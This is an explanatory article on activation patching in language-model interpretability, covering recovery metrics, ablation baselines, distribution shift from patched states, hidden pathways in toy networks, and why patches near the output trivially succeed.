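# Activation patching in deep layers: distribution shift, confounds and matched controls

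## What does activation patching do, and what is its score supposed to show?

Activation patching is a method for finding out which internal states of a neural network matter for its output. The experimenter runs the network on one input and saves an internal state (an "activation"), then runs it on a second input and overwrites the corresponding state with the saved one. If the output moves towards the first input's answer, that is evidence about where the network holds the information separating the two inputs. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computation inside trained networks, and researchers apply it mostly to language models. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it.

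Patching is attractive because it intervenes on a network's internal states. The main alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off those states. A successful probe shows that the property can be recovered from the state, but not that the network uses it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role.

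### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the state at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

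$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

The term $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads. Each head takes a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier positions, using weights it computes. The term $m$ comes from the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales the results into probabilities.

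The residual stream is a sum, so a state patched at layer 20 includes whatever the first twenty layers added at that position. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so patching one position can affect only later layers, and only at that position and those after it.

### One experiment

Heimersheim and Nanda's running example asks how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The second prompt is "The Louvre is in", which calls for "Paris". The experiment takes three forward passes:

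1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal states. This is the source run.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and record the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". This is the base run, still unpatched.
3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" again, but at one chosen site (a layer and token position, or a component there) replace the state with the one from the source run. The remaining layers compute from the altered state as usual.

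The result is the difference between passes 2 and 3. The experimenter usually repeats pass 3 for many sites and plots the effect by layer and position. This requires the two prompts to have the same number of tokens, so that positions correspond.

Parts of such a plot can be predicted without running the model. The two runs have identical states at "The", which precedes the landmark in both prompts, so a patch there does nothing. Copying the landmark's token vectors before the first layer turns one prompt into the other, and copying the final position's state after the last layer transfers the finished answer. The experiment shows the route the information takes in between. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a sweep of this kind on the 12-layer model GPT-2 small. The prompts are "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with "Mary gave", so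 the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". The literature calls this task indirect object identification. In early layers, only a patch at the second subject, the repeated name, flips the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves directly to the final position.

Nanda deliberately reads that plot narrowly, as showing where the information about the repeated name is, but not what the model computes from it. The plot is consistent with two possibilities: the model might detect the duplication at the repeated name and move that result to the end, or it might move the name to the end first and do the comparison there.

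### What the prompt pair tests

A patch can transfer only what differs between the two runs, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if the base prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the states that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian prompt, "Il Colosseo è dentro", finds the states that carry the language, while the model may use the same components to recall the fact in both runs. If both prompts name the Colosseum but one ends with "in the city of" and the other with "in the country of", patching finds the part of the model that determines which attribute to recall.

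Activation patching does not detect what works the same way on both prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not find whatever makes the model expect a country, since both prompts call for one. Small differences in the choice of prompts can also change what patching finds. In "John and Mary … John", the answer is Mary. Changing the prompt to "John and Mary … Mary" changes both who the answer is and whether that person was named first or second. Changing it to "Mary and John … Mary" changes only who the answer is. A head that tracks position will therefore show up in the first experiment but not the second.

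When only one of the two prompts elicits the behaviour of interest, researchers call that prompt clean and the other corrupted. Denoising copies a clean state into the corrupted run to test whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted state into the clean run to test whether the original state was necessary to maintain it. The two can give different results for the same component because the rest of the model is running on a different prompt in each case. Both differ from ablation, which has no source prompt and overwrites the state with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Ablation disrupts anything the state was doing, whereas patching with a well-chosen prompt pair leaves most of that unchanged.

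### How much of the state to copy

Whole-state patching copies the entire residual stream at a site, with nothing learned or selected. Component patching copies only the output of one component there, such as an MLP or a single attention head. The residual stream then changes by the difference between the component's outputs in the two runs and keeps everything else from the base run.

Subspace patching is more selective in another way. It copies the part of the state that lies along chosen directions in the vector space. With $h_b$ for the base state, $h_s$ for the source state and $P$ for the projection onto the chosen directions, the patched state is

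$$h' = h_b + P(h_s - h_b).$$

If $P$ is the identity, this is whole-state patching. If $P$ projects onto one direction out of 768 (the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream), the patch replaces a single number. The formula does not specify how to choose the directions.

### The score

The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". A raw change in it is hard to compare across prompts, so Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, follow earlier work in dividing by the total effect, the change that comes from replacing the whole input:

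$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{base}}}.$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it had as much effect as swapping the prompt. Recovery can also fall outside this range, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, treats as a sign that the patched site interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation. A small denominator also makes the ratio unstable.

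The table below works through the formula for a model with a vocabulary of three words. All the numbers are invented.

| Run | Logit "Paris" | Logit "Rome" | Logit "the" | Logit difference | Recovery | Probability of "Paris" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 16 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 0.98 | Paris |
| Base | 10 | 16 | 12 | −6 | 0 | 0.002 | Rome |
| Patch A | 11 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.27 | the |
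| Patch B | 15 | 15.2 | 12 | −0.2 | 0.48 | 0.44 | Rome |
| Patch C | 12.3 | 12 | 12 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.40 | Paris |

For patch A, the calculation is (3 + 6) / (6 + 6) = 0.75. A ranks highest of the three patches by logit difference but lowest by the probability of "Paris", where B ranks highest. Only C succeeds by accuracy, because it is the only patch that makes "Paris" the top prediction.

The disagreement arises because patch A lowers "Rome" by 8 and raises "Paris" by only 1, and the logit difference combines both changes into one number. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the base run usually gives the rival answer a high score, so any patch that indiscriminately damages the model will lower that score and look like a partial success. In the example, a patch that made all three logits equal would bring the logit difference to 0 and give a recovery score of 0.5, even though it carried no information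 about Paris. They advise checking the two answers separately as well.

Despite this, they trust logit difference most when metrics conflict, for decent reasons. Logit difference cancels out anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a head that boosts every name in the vocabulary. It is also close to linear in the residual stream, so a component that favours one answer by one logit changes the score by about the same amount whatever the baseline. In contrast, adding 2 to an answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

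Zhang and Nanda found cases where the choice of metric changed the conclusion. Two attention heads in GPT-2 small are known to make the correct name less likely in the John-and-Mary task. Patching by probability missed one of them because the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. No patch could lower it by more than that, and detection required a drop of about 0.027. Logit difference caught both heads. In a separate test on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they compared the summed effect of MLP patches at the subject's last token with that at its middle tokens. The ratio was 4.33 by probability, which would make the last token look special, but 1.22 by logit difference, which probably would not.

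Accuracy has the opposite weakness from logit difference, because it changes only when the answer flips. If ten components each contribute a little, accuracy can assign all the credit to the one that happens to flip the answer and none to the other nine. Recent work mostly follows the advice to keep a continuous measure and report more than one measure. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), for example, reports normalised logit difference and the log-probability of each answer.

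### Where the method came from

Scoring an internal state by swapping it has roots in causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting an effect into parts. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave neurons and attention heads the role of the aspirin. They studied gender bias, measuring the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". GPT-2 gave a ratio of about 0.14 after "The nurse said that" and about 13.1 after "The man said that". To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the nurse prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes on the man prompt, which is the same operation as activation patching.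 In GPT-2 small, on a related task about pronouns, intervening on only 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

Geiger and colleagues instead wanted to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Their swap, the interchange intervention, tests a more specific prediction than "the output moves towards the source". In their example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $x+y$ at some location and then adds $z$. The base input is (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), whose sum is 15. If the hypothesis is right, copying the state at that location from the source run into the base run should make the network output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Neither run produces 12 by itself, so this is a fairly demanding test. If the output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, they conclude that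 the location encodes $x+y$ and plays its causal role.

Copying individual neurons can fail to transfer a variable, because a network may store the variable along a direction that doesn't line up with any single neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, using a two-neuron network that computes the logical AND of two inputs. Its hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. The hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94 for the base input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for the source input (1, 1). If the first neuron stored the first input, copying its source value into the base run would make the output true. But the sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold. If the rotation is undone first, the two coordinates are the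 original inputs. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating back then gives the hidden values for (1, 1), and the output is true.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by learning a rotation $R$ of the state. For each training pair, it rotates the base and source states, swaps the coordinates assigned to the hypothesised variable, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ so that the output matches what the hypothesised algorithm gives under the same swap, while the network's weights stay frozen. DAS therefore learns the $P$ in the formula for subspace patching.

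DAS is scored by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. One test used a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, both equal or both unequal. When the hypothesised variables were whether each pair was equal, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the first layer, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of neurons and around 0.5 for chance. Each swap counts as either a match or a mismatch, and the score measures agreement with an algorithm that the researcher proposed. Recovery measures how far the output moves towards the source run, so the two scores are not interchangeable.

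Meng and colleagues applied patching to factual recall under the name causal tracing. They corrupt the run by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, rather than by using a second prompt, which raises questions about how realistic the resulting states are. They then restore one clean state at a time and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise cut that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only up to 1.6. From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall what the model has memorised about the subject. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the procedure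 to a newer kind of language model that fills in masked tokens.

### From a score to a claim about the model

A recovery of 0.75 means that, in one altered run, overwriting a state at a given site moved the logit difference three quarters of the way from its unpatched value to its value in the source run. There is little to dispute in that result, because the experimenter set the state directly and can repeat the run. Researchers usually want to infer something broader, that the model also uses this state for the same purpose when it runs unpatched. Meng and colleagues' proposal about MLPs is an inference of this type.

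Papers differ considerably in how readily they move from a successful patch to a claim about how the unmodified model works. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims". *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, makes the narrower claim that the copied state was sufficient to produce the behaviour in the context of the base prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes the distinction most clearly, saying that a patch is a causal manipulation but that its success need not validate an account of what the unmodified model does. That seems right, so such an account needs further support. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, argues that this support usually consists of assumptions that researchers leave unstated. For patching, its examples include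 the assumptions that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways and that the metric reflects the property of interest.

Even with a sound metric, the step from "this patch moved the output" to "the model uses this state for this purpose" rests on four assumptions:

1. The patched state is realistic. It resembles states that the model reaches on ordinary inputs, so the later layers respond to it as they normally would.
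2. The patch copied only the intended content, such as the identity of the landmark, and not other things that also differed between the two runs.
3. The rest of the model does not change the answer. The measured effect belongs to the patched state, and would not vanish or reverse if other components were in a different condition.
4. A contentless disturbance, of similar size and at the same site, would not have moved the score in the same way.

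## How do patches take a model off its natural distribution, and when does that matter?

During training, a network's later layers receive only states that its earlier layers produce. The network's natural distribution is the distribution of these states over ordinary inputs. A patch can insert a state from outside this distribution, a departure that interpretability researchers call divergence. Training did not optimize how the later layers respond to such a state, so their response may reveal little about what they do on ordinary text. How far a patch diverges depends a lot on what the experimenter inserts.

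### Choosing the replacement value

Zero ablation and mean ablation replace a component's output with zeros or with its dataset average. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, discuss these and other common choices, including:

- Resample ablation, which uses the component's value on another input, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation, which uses its value on a paired prompt, as in the Louvre and Colosseum experiment.
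- Gaussian noising, the corruption used in causal tracing.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral baseline for a component. If a component's output is always close to 5, later layers can come to depend on that constant, and zeroing the component removes the constant along with any information. Mean ablation keeps the constant, but the mean may be a state that no input produces. For example, if the natural states lie on a ring, their mean is in the empty middle.

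Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can damage the output. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need, and only this effect measures how much the component matters. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may contradict information about the input elsewhere in the network, so that the model does something it never did in training.

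To estimate how much of the damage is spoofing, they look for the least harmful constant:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big).$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal output on input $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output when component $A$ is fixed at the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between them. Li and Janson use the term "optimal ablation" for setting $A$ to $a^*$, the constant that minimizes the expected loss. Like $a^*$, zeros, means and random resamples carry no information about the current input, so they all delete the same amount of information. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average over the constants it could be, so it can't be lower than the loss from $a^*$. Any loss above that of $a^*$ must therefore come from spoofing.

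Li and Janson tested the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. For the median component, the damage from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation, 17.7% of that from resample ablation and 11.1% of that from zero ablation. Resampling did more damage than the mean, even though every resampled value is a state the component really produces. A real state from the wrong input carries specific false information, whereas a mean is vaguer. Optimal ablation gives a better estimate of the effect of deleting a component, but nothing in its definition keeps $a^*$ near the natural distribution.

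The correct circuit can even depend on the replacement value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives an example using a transformer compiled from a known program, which has a "ground truth" circuit (the set of components and connections that does the task). One connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs to the circuit. Under resample ablation, cutting the connection changes nothing because the clean and corrupted prompts have the same positions, so the correct circuit for that method leaves it out. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that in trained models, too, changing the corruption may change the circuit that researchers recover for the same model and task.

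### Noise compared with a real prompt

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds Gaussian noise to the vectors of the key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. The other, symmetric token replacement, swaps those tokens for similar ones of the same length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They then restored clean states one site at a time. The restored states are real with both methods, but only token replacement places them in a realistic run.

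The factual recall experiments used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, in line with the earlier causal tracing results, while token replacement gave a barely visible one. The noise peak was two to five times higher, depending on how many layers were restored together.

They also ran the John-and-Mary task on GPT-2 small, corrupting the repeated name and patching each attention head in turn. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. Token replacement and noise led them to detect different heads. With probability as the metric, for example, they detected three of the four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name when they used token replacement, and two when they used noise. Noise also made one first-layer head appear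 to harm performance, although earlier work had found that it helps by attending from the second mention of a name to the first.

Zhang and Nanda looked at attention patterns to find out why. The attention that makes the first-layer head useful largely disappeared under noise, probably because this head reads the noised vectors directly. They then examined the name movers, late heads that copy whichever name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Token replacement preserved this pattern but swapped the two names. Noise divided the attention between them, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other.

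I think the best test of what noise does is to restore the heads that steer the name movers. This brought back the whole logit difference with token replacement (a recovery of 1.04), but about half of it with noise (0.49). If noise had removed only the information about which name was repeated, restoring the heads that supply that information should have repaired the name movers. The shortfall suggests that noise also disrupted something else the name movers depend on.

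Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative and did not claim that noise-based results are illusory. Some of their other results are mixed. For addition and subtraction in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, token replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did, but for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a date with a later year, they describe the two methods' heads as mostly disjoint. That seems a bit strong for logit difference, because each method found five helpful heads and they shared three, although noise also found three apparently harmful heads that replacement did not.

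The comparison is also confounded. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a European landmark, while noise can destroy that too. Restoring an MLP can then recover more information under noise, so part of the higher peak could be a real effect.

They advised using token replacement where possible and noise only where no matching tokens exist. Li and Janson tried a different remedy for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's token vectors with a trained constant. They then restored windows of five attention layers at the last token. The best window recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise. In the middle layers, around 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7%, compared with 7.0% under noise. The peak is higher partly because they trained the constant separately for each set of restored components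 to maximize recovery. This training cannot explain the lower values in the middle layers, which suggest that noise spreads small effects over components that matter little.

Only some researchers have followed the 2023 advice. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that fit formulas to data, cites it as a reason to avoid both zeros and noise. But *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) and *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) still use Gaussian noise at three standard deviations.

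### A real state in the wrong context

Copying a state from another real prompt can still take the model off its natural distribution, because the rest of the run belongs to the base prompt. Zhao warns that the copied value may be incompatible with that run. Suppose an experimenter copies the final position's state from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt, halfway through the model. The final position now holds information about the Louvre, while the landmark's own position still holds information about the Colosseum. Later attention heads read from both positions, and no single prompt produces this pair of states, although each state occurs naturally on its own.

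Component patching can cause the same mismatch within one position, because the residual stream may be a sum that does not occur in normal runs, even when each of its terms does.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A layer reads four numbers and computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4,$$

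and the network's decision is the sign of $y$. On natural inputs $h_1$ always equals $h_2$. The two cancel, and the decision depends only on $h_3$ and $h_4$. Take (1, 1, 1, 1) as the base state, with $y = 1$, and (3, 3, −1, −1) as the source state, with $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and

$$y = 1 - 3 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = -1.$$

This equals the source run's output, so the patch scores a recovery of 1. A researcher could easily conclude that $h_2$ carries the decision, even though its contribution always cancels in natural runs. Copying $h_1$ instead gives $y = 3$, a recovery of −1. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, but the example shows that a value from a natural run can produce a perfect score for the wrong reason. Subspace patching can create a related illusion when the chosen direction activates a normally dormant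 pathway.

### The geometry of mixing two states

Grant and colleagues also show that this kind of mismatch is hard to avoid when a patch copies only some coordinates. Suppose the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Take two of them, $c + u$ and $c + v$, and build a patched state with the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other. Its squared distance from the centre is

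$$\|\hat h - c\|^2 = u_1^2 + v_2^2.$$

The patched state lies outside the disc whenever its squared distance from the centre exceeds $r^2$. In the worst case, $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$ are both on the edge, and the patched state is $(r, r)$. Its distance from the centre is $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$, about 41% more than the disc's radius. If natural states cover the disc evenly, about 9% of random pairs give a patched state outside it.

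The result also applies to shapes other than discs. Given values that each coordinate takes in some natural state, we can build their combination by starting from a natural state with the right first coordinate, then copying in each remaining coordinate from a natural state that has the right value there. If patching never leaves the natural set, the finished combination must belong to it. So coordinate patching is safe for all pairs only if every such combination occurs naturally. A convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

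Patching a subset of coordinates always produces a natural state only if every combination of their values occurs naturally, which is unlikely for real states. If high values of one coordinate never occur with low values of another, some patch will combine them. DAS has the same problem along the axes it learns. If the natural states fill a disc, for example, some patches will land outside it however the axes are rotated. Whole-state patching avoids this problem because copying every coordinate reproduces the source state, but that state can still be inconsistent with the rest of the run.

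### Measuring divergence in language models

The geometric argument shows that some patches must diverge, but not how far typical ones do. Grant and colleagues measured three methods on language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average states of two conditions. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 100 contexts and four token positions at each layer.
- A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a state as a combination of a few learned features and then rebuilds it. They took 2,000 rebuilt states from layer 25 of the same model, without editing any features.
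- For Boundless DAS, a version of DAS for large models, they took 1,000 patched states from an existing experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Their main measure is the earth mover's distance. It treats the natural states and the patched states as two clouds of points, and asks how far the points of one cloud must move, on average, to turn it into the other. For two sets of $N$ states, $h_1, \dots, h_N$ and $\hat h_1, \dots, \hat h_N$, this amounts to

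$$\text{EMD} = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|h_i - \hat h_{\pi(i)}\|,$$

where $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing and the minimum is over all such pairings. Grant and colleagues use a standard approximation.

The raw distance between intervened and natural states means little on its own, because even two samples of natural states differ. The baseline was therefore the distance between natural states and a second natural set, made up of the states the interventions were supposed to imitate. All three methods exceeded this baseline. The result for sparse autoencoders is perhaps the most surprising, since they were only meant to reproduce the original state.

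Some experiments go much further, such as work cited by Grant and colleagues that multiplies feature values by up to 15. Even a modest step can take a model off its natural states if those states lie along a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies a case where a model's states trace a curve as the mean of a number distribution goes from 300 to 700. Steering in a straight line between points on this curve pushed the model's predictions well away from the target distribution, while steering along the curve kept them much closer.

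However, measuring distance at only one site can miss a distribution shift because it ignores the other positions. Whole-state patches copied from a representative set of prompts would score at about the baseline, since every copied state is natural on its own. A large distance also doesn't show that an experiment's conclusion is wrong, as Grant and colleagues note about their own measurements.

### When divergence changes nothing

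A patched state can lie far from every natural state without affecting the output. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$. If a patch adds a vector $v$ from the null space of $W$, meaning $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and all later computation is unchanged.

Grant and colleagues generalise this to any function $\psi$, which can be the whole of the network after the patched site. Its behavioural null-space, relative to a set of states $X$, is

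$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}.$$

They call divergence in this space harmless to claims about what $\psi$ computes as a whole.

Divergence can also be harmless because the later layers don't use fine detail. Suppose that on ordinary inputs, one coordinate is 1 when another is low and 3 when the other is high, but the network uses only the sign of the first. Copying the 1 into a state where the other coordinate is high creates a combination that never occurs on ordinary inputs. The sign is still positive, so the output doesn't change. This would not mislead an experimenter looking for the coordinates that matter to the network.

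### When a patch opens a hidden pathway

Divergence becomes a problem when it activates a computation that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues call such a computation a hidden pathway, and they call the divergence pernicious if it undermines the claim the experiment was meant to support. A patch can give the expected answer through a hidden pathway. This wrong-mechanism success is the worst outcome for a researcher because it looks like confirmation.

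They built a small network in which this happens. It has four inputs and three hidden units. Each unit uses the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The score is $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Only four states occur naturally, two for each class.

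The experimenter wants to turn B into A with a mean-difference patch. The average class-A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average class-B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the patch adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class-B state.

| State | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
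| A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Average of A | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

The patch flips both class-B states, so it succeeds completely when measured by accuracy. But in case 1, the whole score comes from $u_3$, which is zero for all four natural states. The patch lowers $h_4$ to −0.5, a value it never takes naturally, so the input to $u_3$ becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5.

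Case 2 works through $u_1$, the same unit the network uses to classify the first class-A state. The patch produces the same hidden units as that state, (0.25, 0, 0), but here the 0.25 comes from $h_4$, whose value is left over from class B and is zero in both natural class-A states. The patched $h_1$ and $h_2$ contribute 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5 to $u_1$, which the −0.5 in the formula cancels.

As a check, Grant and colleagues project the patched state onto the nearest mixture of natural class-A states and find that the flip disappears. They take this as confirmation that divergence caused the flip, but the check seems to support that conclusion less strongly than they suggest. Both patched states project onto the average of class A, which the network assigns to class B, as the table's last row shows. That average is the only point with a score of zero on the line between the two class-A states.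 The check also removes the flip in case 2, where $u_3$ was never active, so it is not specific to the hidden pathway.

The network also shows that distance is a poor guide to harm. Adding (2, 0, 5, −3) to any state moves it by about 6.2 but leaves all three hidden units unchanged, because the contributions to each unit cancel. The patched state in case 1 is only about 0.87 from the nearest class-A state, yet it activates the hidden pathway.

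A hand-built network can show that it is possible for a patch to succeed through the wrong mechanism, but not that this is common. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) found almost no successful patches that relied on individual units outside their natural range in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, though a restricted form of DAS produced candidates in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Changes that appear only in another context

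A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect in the experiment and then alter the output somewhere else. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They illustrate it by extending the same network with a third class, C, and a number $v_4$ that represents the context. The three output scores are now

$$\begin{aligned}
y_A &= u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3\\
y_B &= 0.25\\
y_C &= u_3 + v_4 - 1
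\end{aligned}$$

The highest score wins, and a tie goes to the earlier letter.

For the patched case 1, $u_3 = 0.5$. This gives $y_A = 0.25$, $y_B = 0.25$ and $y_C = v_4 - 0.5$. The network answers A, as the experimenter hoped, until $v_4$ exceeds 0.75. Beyond that it answers C. For natural states, $u_3$ is zero and $y_C$ is only $v_4 - 1$, so none of them gives C until $v_4$ exceeds 1.25. Between 0.75 and 1.25, the patch therefore produces an answer that no natural state would. (Grant and colleagues give the upper end as 1, which is narrower than their numbers allow.)

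An experimenter who ran every test at $v_4 = 0$ would not detect the problem. The patched case 2 avoids it because its hidden units match those of a natural class-A state, so the output layer gives the same output for both in any context. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report divergence outside the null-space and test whether a patch's effect holds across contexts. They acknowledge that testing every context is infeasible, so a clean result on a limited set of prompts can't rule out a dormant change.

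### Harm depends on the claim

Whether a particular divergence matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. In the small network's original two-class task, adding this vector turns B into A for both class-B states. Someone who only wants to control the output there may not care which unit produces the change. But a researcher who concluded that the network normally recognises class A through $u_3$ would be wrong, however well the patch scored.

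Divergence can matter even in the null-space of a weight matrix $W$. If $Wv = 0$, adding $v$ leaves the result of the matrix multiplication unchanged, but it can still change the individual products that add up to that result. A claim about what one weight contributes would then be wrong. Conversely, a researcher might push a state along $v$ on purpose, to test whether the network ignores that direction. Grant and colleagues conclude that there can be no complete list of harmless divergences without first deciding which claims matter, because whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim.

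Liu and Chen therefore tie their definition to one common claim, that the patched state acts through the model's own mechanism. They count a patch as pernicious for this claim if the patched run's decision depends on downstream computation that does not occur in natural runs with the same output. By that definition, patched case 1 is pernicious and case 2 is not, even though case 2's score comes from a value of $h_4$ that no class-A state has.

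## Why are patches in deep layers harder to interpret?

Researchers often patch each layer in turn and infer that the model performs the relevant computation in the layers with the largest effects. Deep layers distort this comparison, even when every copied state is natural. Near the output, some patches must succeed and others must fail, whatever the model has learned. The final position also gathers information from the rest of the prompt, so copying its state late in the model can transfer much more than the variable under study.

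### Why a patch near the output has to succeed

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call a set of sites a cut if everything that differs between the two runs can reach the output only through the states there. They describe two kinds of complete cut:

- All positions of one layer. The two prompts must have the same length, and each layer must read only the states of the layer before it.
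- The readout, which is the last layer's output at the final position. Only a normalisation step and the conversion to logits follow it.

Whole-state patching at a complete cut $C$ gives exactly the total effect. Let $z(x)$ be the logit difference on input $x$, $h_C(x)$ the states at the cut, and $F$ the computation after it, so that $z(x) = F(h_C(x))$. With $x_s$ for the source input and $x_b$ for the base input, the proof takes two lines:

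$$\begin{aligned}
z_{\text{patched}} &= F(h_C(x_s)) = z(x_s)\\
z_{\text{patched}} - z(x_b) &= z(x_s) - z(x_b) = \text{total effect}
\end{aligned}$$

Patching at the readout gives a recovery of 1 for any pair of prompts with a nonzero total effect, even in a network with random weights. A perfect score there doesn't show that the last layer computes the variable, because the model may have computed the answer ten layers earlier.

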